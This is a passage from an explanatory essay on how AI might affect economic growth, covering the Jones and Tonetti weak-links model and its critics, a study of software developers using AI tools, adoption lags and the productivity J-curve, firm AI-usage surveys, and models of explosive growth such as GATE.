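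The gap is a lower bound, and it depends on the further premise that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this premise with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

They also needed to know how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool, to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, machines did 33% of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

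The paper calls this measurement "heroic", and the main finding depends heavily on it. If the true automation rate were half as high, the lower bound on the gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimated gap also changed between drafts, from at least 5 points a year in the February abstract (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026) to at least 3 in March.

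They use these estimates to calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while existing machines kept improving. Productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower, because the machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks while the other two thirds held the economy back.

To project the future, they add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas. The ideas improve machines a great deal and people a little, so firms automate more tasks, output rises, and more money is available for research. They assume people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a number they chose "via introspection" to fit the low baseline.

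### Projections for 2040 and beyond

Jones and Tonetti run the model twice. In one run, the automation of private business continues as it has in the past. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past automation continues | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between machines and people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
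| Human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend by 2060 | Without limit before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

They describe the two runs as extremes and say reality is likely to fall between them. The computer-industry run starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the 2% that US income per person has averaged since 1870, so it doesn't describe the economy so far well. It could still describe a later period if AI changed how quickly all machines improve.

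Jones's slides of May 2026 raise growth in the computer-industry run from almost 10% to 13%, and Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates the 13% figure to 2040. The post also reports that the model now uses an elasticity of 0.2. A lower elasticity alone would slow growth in this model, so other inputs must have changed too.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti consider three cases. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the outcome depends on how strongly extra output feeds back, through research and automation, into further growth. In the past-automation run, the three paths are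 indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a talk in which Jones and Tonetti put the delay before any explosion at about 75 years.

The feedback is a number that the authors write as Φ. Below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at

$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. Above 1, growth accelerates without limit. The past-automation run has a Φ of 0.95 and therefore heads for 19% a year, although it takes a very long time to get there. With a Φ of 0.90 it would head for 9%, and with anything above 1 it would explode. The model is thus much more informative about the next few decades than about the next few centuries. Other models of automated research depend on the same elasticity, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites one in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks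 if automation advances fast enough.

### Objections to the model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the paper as an account of past automation but doubts that it will change any AI optimist's mind. He writes that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its building blocks, and that almost nothing in it is specific to AI. He was responding to an earlier draft, in which output is 4% higher by 2040.

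One change is to let firms choose which problems to research. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves all machines according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Jones's slides support Coey here, since they state that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns. But firms have had the same incentive for a century, and the tasks people still do may be the ones on which research has made the least progress.

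Coey also questions whether discovery will work the same way once AI takes part. Jones and Tonetti set a parameter, φ, at −2, which means new ideas become much harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Coey thinks AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If φ rose to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the past-automation run would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. He adds that the model can't represent AI improving itself, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas.

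Another proposal is to add digital workers, AI systems whose number grows with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti could fairly answer that capital already fills this role in their model, because firms can give any task to a machine that does it more cheaply. Digital workers might speed up automation, but they wouldn't raise output on tasks that AI can't do.

His last point is that in the model, each task is done by either a machine or a person, while people often work with AI on the same task. If AI made nurses and teachers better at their jobs, the weak links would improve faster than 0.5% a year. If some tasks always need people, long-run growth equals the rate at which the weak links improve, so doubling that rate would double long-run growth. The AI assistant in the customer service study that Acemoglu used helped workers do their jobs better in this way.

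Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and he doesn't quantify his own. Jones and Tonetti's draft of 29 March doesn't mention his essay, which came out eighteen days earlier. The computer-industry run partly addresses his complaint that recent progress in AI should change the estimates. But the draft keeps the single stock of ideas and the either-or choice within each task, so it leaves most of his objections unanswered.

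Bayesian Investor objects instead that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may still do for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy and other physical limits would then be the weak links.

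The disagreement is therefore mostly about robots. The post's evidence is two papers on robot dexterity and a trend in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, which the author assumes will extend to physical work. This is weak support for a robot workforce by 2030, but the logic is sound, because growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model once machines can do every task.

### Where the estimated elasticity comes from

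Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A review of many such studies finds an average of 0.3, while one recent paper finds 0.4 to 0.5 and another finds 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds because the figures include the effect of firms automating tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is between fixed tasks.

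Their other evidence is the income that computers earn. A computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US private-business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs were above 1, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper. The fall is a Baumol effect and suggests that the elasticity is below 1. Capital as a whole still earns a larger share than it did in 2000, because machines have taken over more tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) similarly finds in theory that when tasks complement each other, the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect and capital's share rises.

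All these estimates come from economies in which people still did a large part of the work. None covers an economy where nine tenths of tasks are almost free, and a function with a constant elasticity assumes that the elasticity would be the same there. It might rise if people find ways around the scarce tasks, as shops did when they introduced self-service, or fall if customers insist on a person for the last tasks. The caps depend heavily on the elasticity. With nine tenths of tasks free and workers able to move to the rest, output can rise at most 27-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 10,000-fold at 0.75.

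GATE shows that the elasticity alone doesn't determine growth. Potlogea and Ho use a substitution parameter of −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's value. Growth in their simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Even under more conservative assumptions, with uncertain investors, underinvestment in research and workers who can't change tasks, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

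Potlogea and Ho report that even much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent the acceleration. Much of the difference from Jones and Tonetti's results must therefore come from how quickly AI takes over tasks and how much people invest in it. GATE's default settings call for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, and Potlogea and Ho consider its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out the slow spread of technology and the need for robots.

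### A test on software developers

Software is a good place to look for weak links because AI has advanced furthest there and each step of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' activity changed.

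They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete whole assignments alone. The table shows developers' output after adopting all three, as a multiple of their output before.

| What the researchers counted | Output after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
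| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The weak-link argument predicts this gap, since people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, close to the value Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy.

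The agreement is encouraging, but the study's estimate applies to successive steps in making software, while the growth model needs one for all the tasks in the economy. The study's model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, like the worked example in which workers stay where they are. If developers spend less time writing code and more time reviewing it, more of the gain should reach users, but firms may need years to reorganise this way.

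Some of the drop from one row to the next may come from how the researchers measure output, since AI tends to write longer code, which raises the line count without adding anything useful. The figures for releases are also less certain than those for commits. Developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 29% more releases, while those who adopted the supervised agents from GitHub or OpenAI showed no clear increase. Releases rose gradually after adoption, so the final effect could be larger.

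The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so they may have done so just as a busy period began. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI. Commits rose by 23% in the long run after developers adopted it, compared with 109% for the supervised AI agents, so busy periods can't explain most of the effect. Claude Code's effect grew sharply after Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that better models can ease some of the human bottlenecks.

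Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the extra software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and the Chrome Web Store, but barely on SourceForge, a software download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase on any of the four. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, and they can't show whether the new apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. Better AI could fix poor apps, but if people have no spare time for more apps, their attention will remain a weak link however good AI gets at coding.

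## How long firms take to adopt a technology

Some of the economists who answered Karger and colleagues' questions expect little change in growth, partly because they think firms will take time to put AI to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also rely on this delay in arguing that AI will spread over decades. Others expect AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies did. A firm may be waiting for any of four things, each with different remedies, though both sides tend to speak of a single adoption lag.

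### Four kinds of delay

A firm can buy an AI subscription and have its staff start using it the same day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Lower prices would speed up buying a little, and so would fewer AI mistakes, because a tool that staff must check saves less work.

Reorganising work around AI takes longer than giving staff an AI tool. An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot has changed very little. To gain more, it has to decide which claims AI may settle alone, connect the AI to its records, retrain people and change what managers oversee. It would finish sooner if AI could handle whole claims, or if the insurer could copy a design that already worked for a competitor.

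AI also needs chips and electricity, and economists in the survey pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build. More spending shortens this wait because companies can build many sites at once. Faster planning decisions would also help, and more efficient models would let existing chips serve more users.

Some uses of AI also need legal permission. Clancy lists clinical trials for new drugs, planning permission for buildings, clearance for autonomous aircraft, and licences for professions from law to plumbing. According to AI Frontiers, a hospital that wants AI to read scans must deal with rules on medical devices, malpractice liability, insurers' payment codes and state medical boards. Legislators could speed adoption by settling who pays when an algorithm misses a tumour. Clancy expects such rules to change eventually, at the pace of democratic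 politics. Besiroglu replies that AI would be so valuable that people would have strong reasons to remove or bypass the rules, though he concedes that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy and calls the outcome uncertain.

The total time depends on whether these delays overlap. Suppose buying takes one year, reorganising eight, building five and getting permission six. A firm would need 20 years to do these one after another, but eight to do them all at once. In the second case, halving the wait for permission would save no time, because reorganising would still take eight years.

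### Electric motors and computers

Economists usually cite electricity to show how long firms can take to reorganise around a new technology. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper made this the standard example, found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in US factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

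Factories had run on a central steam engine, which drove each machine through long shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts. They saved more once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. TFP growth in US manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David linked about half of that increase to the spread of these motors.

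Computers also took decades to produce a productivity boom. Large companies were using them by the 1960s, and personal computers reached offices around 1980. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Annual US TFP growth then rose by 0.6 percentage points in the late 1990s, according to an estimate that Karger and colleagues cite, but the boom faded in the following decade. An AI boom of the same size would be at the top of the OECD's original range.

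The length of these lags depends on the chosen start date. AI Frontiers gives 40 years for electrification and 20 for computers, while *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) dates computing from the 1960s to the 2000s, which makes it as slow as electricity. AI has likewise been spreading for about four years if the count starts with ChatGPT, but for well over a decade if it starts with the machine learning that online retailers and advertisers used before then.

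### Lags across many technologies

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured adoption lags for 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They define the lag as the number of years by which the best version of a technology in use in a country trails the best in the world. They estimated it by comparing how use of each technology, such as the number of telephone lines relative to GDP, grew in different countries. If two countries' usage curves have the same shape, the country whose curve starts later has the longer lag.

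The average adoption lag is 42 years, but it has shortened a great deal over time. The spindle took 119 years on average to spread beyond Europe, as Porter reported in the *New York Times*, while most technologies invented since the 1950s took 7 to 18 years.

These figures are a poor guide to how fast US firms will adopt AI. Many of the countries in the average are poor and far from where the technology began. The lag also measures only when a technology arrives. Comin and Mestieri separately estimated how intensively each country then used it, and found that countries outside the West used technologies about half as intensively as Western ones. Arrival times have converged over two centuries, but the gap in intensity has widened, and that gap accounts for the growing income gap between rich and poor countries in the twentieth century. A technology can therefore arrive quickly and still add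 little to output for decades.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising can make productivity look worse before it improves. For example, a firm might have 100 staff who produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units a year, and measured output per worker falls by 10%. In the third year, all 100 work in production and make 120 units.

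The redesign was an investment. Statisticians would have recorded a new machine as one, but they mostly miss the redesign because nobody sold it. Measured productivity therefore understates what the firm achieved in the first two years. Later it overstates the gain, because the redesign raises output but was mostly left out of recorded investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

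*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) uses simulated firm data to show what such a curve might look like. Productivity is 1.5% lower in the year of adoption, 2.5% higher a year later and 6.1% higher after five years. The simulation was designed to include the dip, so these results aren't evidence that real firms follow the curve.

In a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. They could have been at the bottom of a J-curve, still learning to use the tools, or the tools may not have been good enough for the work. Flat productivity could likewise reflect either a J-curve or a lack of any benefit from the technology. The earliest adopters should start to pull ahead after a few years if the J-curve is right, but not if there is no benefit.

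### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In November 2025 it broadened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, under the old wording, grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg estimates that adoption rose by 1.2 percentage points a year until around August 2024 and by 4.4 points a year afterwards, but describes the turning point as exploratory.

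Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists results from the newer series. The share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, or about 8 percentage points a year. It rose 2.2 points in the 24 weeks to early May and 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks. Following an executive order, the government then changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the survey question, and the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new wording, so a small change since October may reflect the wording.

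Firms' use of AI has kept up with their plans. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and by October the actual share was slightly higher. Firms used to be too optimistic. In late 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%, according to a government working paper cited by TechInformed.

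If adoption rises by 8 percentage points a year, AI would reach half of businesses, the level at which Goldman Sachs' forecast starts, in late 2029. It would reach half sooner if larger firms counted for more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment.

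Other surveys find far higher rates, largely because their respondents differ. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey, in which more than a third of respondents work for companies with over $1 billion in revenue. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had completed the bank's training programme for small businesses, and who aren't typical of small firms.

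| Survey | Who answered | Firms using AI | Sign of deeper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, October 2026 | Businesses of all sizes | 25% | No figure |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives | 69% | Executives use it 1.5 hours a week |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people, many at large companies | 89% | 44% are scaling it across the company |
| The Tribune | 2,473 small-business owners | 86% | 15% have fully integrated it |

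The surveys agree that light use is much more common than deep use. The hour and a half a week that executives spend using AI is about 4% of a 40-hour week, close to the share of factory power that electric motors supplied in 1899. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one covers time and the other machinery. AI reached that level in about three years, while motors took 17, but almost all of AI's lead over electricity so far is in how quickly firms have bought it.

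In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although the share scaling AI had risen from 38% to 44%. Eight in ten said it had improved their own productivity, but METR's trial is a reason to discount such impressions. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov's survey said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly half a percentage point a year, which is well above Acemoglu's forecast and far below what the heads of AI companies predict.

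Only about 6% of McKinsey's respondents attribute at least 5% of profit to AI and call its impact significant, and that share hasn't grown either. These organisations redesign their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. This fits the lesson of the electric motor, although well-run companies may be better at both redesigning workflows and making money.

Health care offers a partial test of the legal delay. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether AI spreads in regulated sectors. In early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used it, slightly more than businesses overall, so licensing and liability haven't kept AI out of clinics. But the figure includes use in any business function, so a clinic that drafts its letters with AI counts the same as one that lets AI diagnose patients, and the rules mostly restrict uses like diagnosis.

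### Whether AI will spread faster

People who expect fast adoption argue that AI can help install itself, because it can write the software that connects it to a firm's records and may be able to prepare the paperwork that regulators want. There is some evidence for the claim about software. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. But the share reporting an effect on profit didn't change, and the developers whom Demirer and colleagues followed saved far more code than they released. Writing the software was apparently not the slowest part of the job, and AI can't do much to shorten the time a legislature takes.

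New firms can design their work around AI from the start, so they don't need to reorganise. Yotzov and colleagues find higher use at younger firms. But new firms start small. If firms built around AI produce 1% of output today and grow 30% faster than the rest each year, they will take more than 17 years to reach half of the economy. If their output doubled relative to the rest every year, they would get there in under seven. AI could therefore spread through new firms much faster than electrification did, but this would still take most of a decade even with extraordinary growth, unless established firms copied or bought the newcomers.

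A third argument, from Besiroglu, is that past automation replaced small pieces of production and required many costly changes around each one, whereas AI that could do everything a person does would take over large numbers of tasks at once with fewer changes. Companies already know how to fit in new employees, and an AI that worked like one could fill the same role and follow the same instructions. Clancy replies that much of a job isn't written down, so the AI might have to learn it on site as slowly as a human apprentice. Unlike apprentices, though, all copies of the AI could use what one of them had learned.

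Nobody can test this properly yet, because no AI system does whole jobs across the economy. The nearest evidence is on AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among the largest companies but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. If agents needed little adapting to each firm, the smaller companies should have been able to keep up. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that, among the small-business owners in Goldman Sachs' survey who use AI, 86% use chatbots and 18% use agents.

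The factory owners who swapped a steam engine for one big electric motor without reorganising their factories did it quickly but gained little. AI workers could bring much larger savings, since wages make up more than half of the cost of production, but firms would still have to reorganise to get any further gains.

### When a delay lowers the peak

A delay can postpone a boom without shrinking it. In Comin and Mestieri's model, part of a technology's productivity depends on how advanced the best version in use is. In simplified form, this part is

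$$A(t) = e^{\gamma (t-D)}$$

where γ is the rate at which the best version in the world improves, t is the year and D is the lag. If the frontier improves by 10% a year and every firm is always ten years behind, firms have only 37% of the productivity they would have at the frontier. But their productivity also grows by 10% a year, because each year they adopt what was new ten years ago. The lag lowers the level and leaves the growth rate alone.

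Comin and Mestieri assume that each technology's adoption lag in each country stays constant over time. If the lag can change, the growth rate becomes γ × (1 − the yearly change in the lag).

| What happens to the lag | Firms' productivity growth when the frontier improves 10% a year |
|---|---|
| Stays at ten years | 10% |
| Grows by half a year every year | 5% |
| Shrinks by one year every year | 20% |

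When AI improves faster than firms can absorb it, the lag grows and the economy benefits from only part of the progress. This may be happening in 2026, as capabilities are rising quickly while profits from AI are flat. If firms later catch up, growth will temporarily be faster than progress at the frontier. Besiroglu expects something like this, with sudden spurts of growth when the last obstacles are removed and the delayed gains arrive.

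Fast growth after a delay requires firms to catch up at about the same time. Suppose AI eventually raises output by 50%. If every firm waits ten years and then makes the change within the same five, growth is 8.4 percentage points a year higher during those five years, the same boost as without the wait. If firms make the change at different times over 20 years, the boost is only 2 points a year, and over 40 years it is 1 point. In the Census figures, large firms are far ahead of small ones, which looks more like staggered adoption.

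Clancy adds that slow progress can shrink the boom. While firms work through the obstacles, the Baumol effect may enlarge the sectors where AI helps least, leaving less of the economy for AI to speed up once the obstacles are gone.

Delays in building power plants and chip factories can also lower the growth rate if AI's earnings pay for more AI. If each round of investment takes a year and increases the amount of AI by half, AI grows by 50% a year. If construction delays stretch each round to four years, AI grows by about 11% a year as long as the delays persist.

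## The argument for explosive growth

Growth of 30% a year needs a loop in which output pays for more of whatever produces output. Investment in machines is such a loop today, but it runs down. The number of workers doesn't rise with investment, so each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. People who expect explosive growth think AI could remove that limit. Their argument has four premises:

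1. AI can do most or all of the work that people do.
2. Companies can build AI workers as they build machines, so the workforce grows with investment.
3. A richer economy buys more AI workers and more research.
4. Research produces new ideas faster than ideas get harder to find.

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers of explosive growth, and only one of them needs all four steps of the argument. Another needs just a fast-growing AI workforce, with no new ideas. The third is a burst of automation over a few years. A tenfold rise in output over eight years means growth of 33% a year, even if growth slows afterwards, while the same rise over thirty years means only 8% a year.

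Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research alone might not. AI could therefore cause explosive growth by replacing workers throughout production, even if it doesn't transform science.

### Replacing labour

Much of the later work builds on a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which treated AI as the latest stage of automation. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, AI that automates research could produce a singularity, in which a model's output becomes infinite in a finite time. But growth can also stay limited even when machines do nearly every task, because the few remaining tasks hold back total output.

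Korinek and Suh's simulations show how strongly growth depends on those last tasks. In the simulations, AI automates tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. In the business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no upper limit, so people always have something left to do. In the other two scenarios, AI can eventually do every task, after twenty years in one and after five in the other.

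The two economies end up growing at nearly the same rate, 18% a year on the slower path and about 19% on the faster one, where output doubles every four years. The speed of the transition determines when fast growth starts, and the rate after that probably depends on how quickly the economy can turn output into more machines.

The main objection to this premise is that AI may never do all the work, or may take many decades to do the physical part. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that many critics don't take seriously an AI that could flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks. In this reply, they defend the claim that growth would explode if such an AI existed, but they give no reason to expect one soon.

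### Building a workforce

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to exceed 30% a year. They use the production function from the start of this debate, in which labour has a weight of 0.7, hold technology constant and let investment add AI workers as well as machines. The condition is

$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

where c is the cost of building an AI system that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that the economy invests.

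To estimate c, they compare a chip with a brain. When they wrote, a dollar's worth of AI hardware performed about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is that the human brain performs about 3 × 10^22 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives $15,000 per worker. At that price, the economy has to invest 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done.

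Growth in this model is proportional to c raised to the power −0.7, so if AI workers cost ten times as much, growth would fall from 30% to about 6%. The formula also leaves out wear. If chips and machines lost a tenth of their value each year, the 30% would become 20%. With the same wear and the tenfold price, the AI workforce couldn't grow by reinvesting its earnings, because replacing worn-out hardware would take more than the economy invests.

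Matching the brain's calculations also isn't enough to do a worker's job. The $15,000 assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it covers only computing, not the body an AI plumber would need.

Price changes since 2023 support the argument. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of its research, includes an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Another estimate, from October 2026, is that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, compared with a US labour force of about 165 million people. Agents don't need sleep but can't yet do most of those people's jobs, so the comparison shows only that hardware for a very large AI workforce is already on order.

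### Reinvesting the output

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson argues in a 2021 report that economies had a loop of this kind until about 1900. More output fed more people, and more people found more ideas. The loop broke when birth rates fell in richer countries. AI could restore it, because the number of AI workers would depend on investment rather than birth rates.

Explosive growth would require the economy to invest far more in AI than it does now. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, growth is fastest when 70% of all investment goes to AI workers. If the economy invests 20% of its output, that is 14% of output. According to Epoch AI's list, US spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share but a tenth of that 14%.

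People might also save less, because anyone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has a reason to spend more now. But AI could increase saving by raising the return on investment and concentrating income among the people who save the most. Erdil and Besiroglu don't claim to know which effect would be larger.

### What the GATE model adds

GATE combines these three premises in one simulation of the world economy. Investment pays for computing power (compute) and for better chips and algorithms. Some of the compute trains larger models, which can do more tasks, and the rest runs AI workers on those tasks. Output then rises, and part of it goes back into AI.

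*GATE* (2025) assumes that, between a starting point and full automation, each tenfold increase in the compute used to train the largest model lets AI do the same additional share of tasks. In the default version, a hypothetical planner who knows this rule in advance chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, puts growth during the period of automation at 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho found growth above 20% when AI could do 30% of tasks, which is still below the explosive threshold. The model reaches that threshold only when AI can do 50% to 70% of tasks, or around full automation under their more conservative assumptions.

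A lower elasticity of substitution matters little at first but much more as automation spreads. If workers move to the remaining tasks, the weak-links formula implies that making 30% of tasks free raises the combined output of all labour tasks at most 2.5-fold at GATE's default elasticity of 0.6, and 1.7-fold at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. With 70% of tasks free, the limits are 21-fold and less than 6-fold. At 30%, the limits would allow about five years of 20% annual growth with an elasticity of 0.6, and less than three years with 0.3. Unless automation continues, a lower elasticity would therefore shorten a boom more than prevent it.

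GATE lists some omissions that could make its growth estimates too high and others that could make them too low. Besides robots, the model leaves out data and competition between firms. It also leaves out technical progress outside AI and doesn't let AI automate research, both of which could raise growth. Its explosive growth comes from the number of AI workers, so it is little help in judging whether new ideas would keep coming fast enough.

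The clearest sign of trouble with the model is how much AI investment it recommends. By default, its planner initially spends $25 trillion on AI, or 24% of world output. Accounting for uncertainty about how far automation can go lowers this to around 15%, which is still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho suggest that today's investors may be spending too little, though they admit they can't explain the gap. But investors may be right that automation will cost more than the model assumes.

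### The idea production function

The fourth premise depends on how research turns into progress. Economists describe this with an idea production function:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is 0, existing knowledge has no effect on the speed of discovery. If φ is positive, existing knowledge speeds discovery up, and if φ is negative, it slows discovery down, because the easy ideas have already been found.

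Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\phi-1} R^{\lambda}$$

If research effort stays the same and φ is below 1, growth slows as A rises. Societies have kept technology growing by hiring more researchers. AI could change this. An algorithm that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R would rise in step with A. Replacing R with A gives

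$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\phi+\lambda-1}$$

The growth rate now rises over time if φ + λ is more than 1, which for φ below 1 is the same as

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1$$

If λ = 0.75, the ratio is 0.75 when φ = 0 and 1.5 when φ = 0.5. In the table, technology initially grows 10% a year in both cases.

| Years | Technology, φ = 0 | Growth rate | Technology, φ = 0.5 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
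| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.7% | 16 | 20% |
| 30 | 9 | 5.7% | 256 | 40% |
| 40 | 16 | 5% | Infinite | Infinite |

When the ratio is below 1, automated researchers still speed up growth at first, but growth then fades. When it is above 1, the model reaches a singularity in year 40. No real economy could do that, so the equation stops describing the world at some point before then. In the model, a modest change in φ, which nobody can observe directly, can determine whether growth slows or explodes.

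According to the equation, progress could slow down even with machines doing all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too sure when he wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of the return to research

When technology and research effort both grow steadily, λ/(1 − φ) equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so economists can estimate the ratio without knowing λ or φ separately. Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of 0.32 for US productivity, from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research effort has had to grow about three times as fast as productivity.

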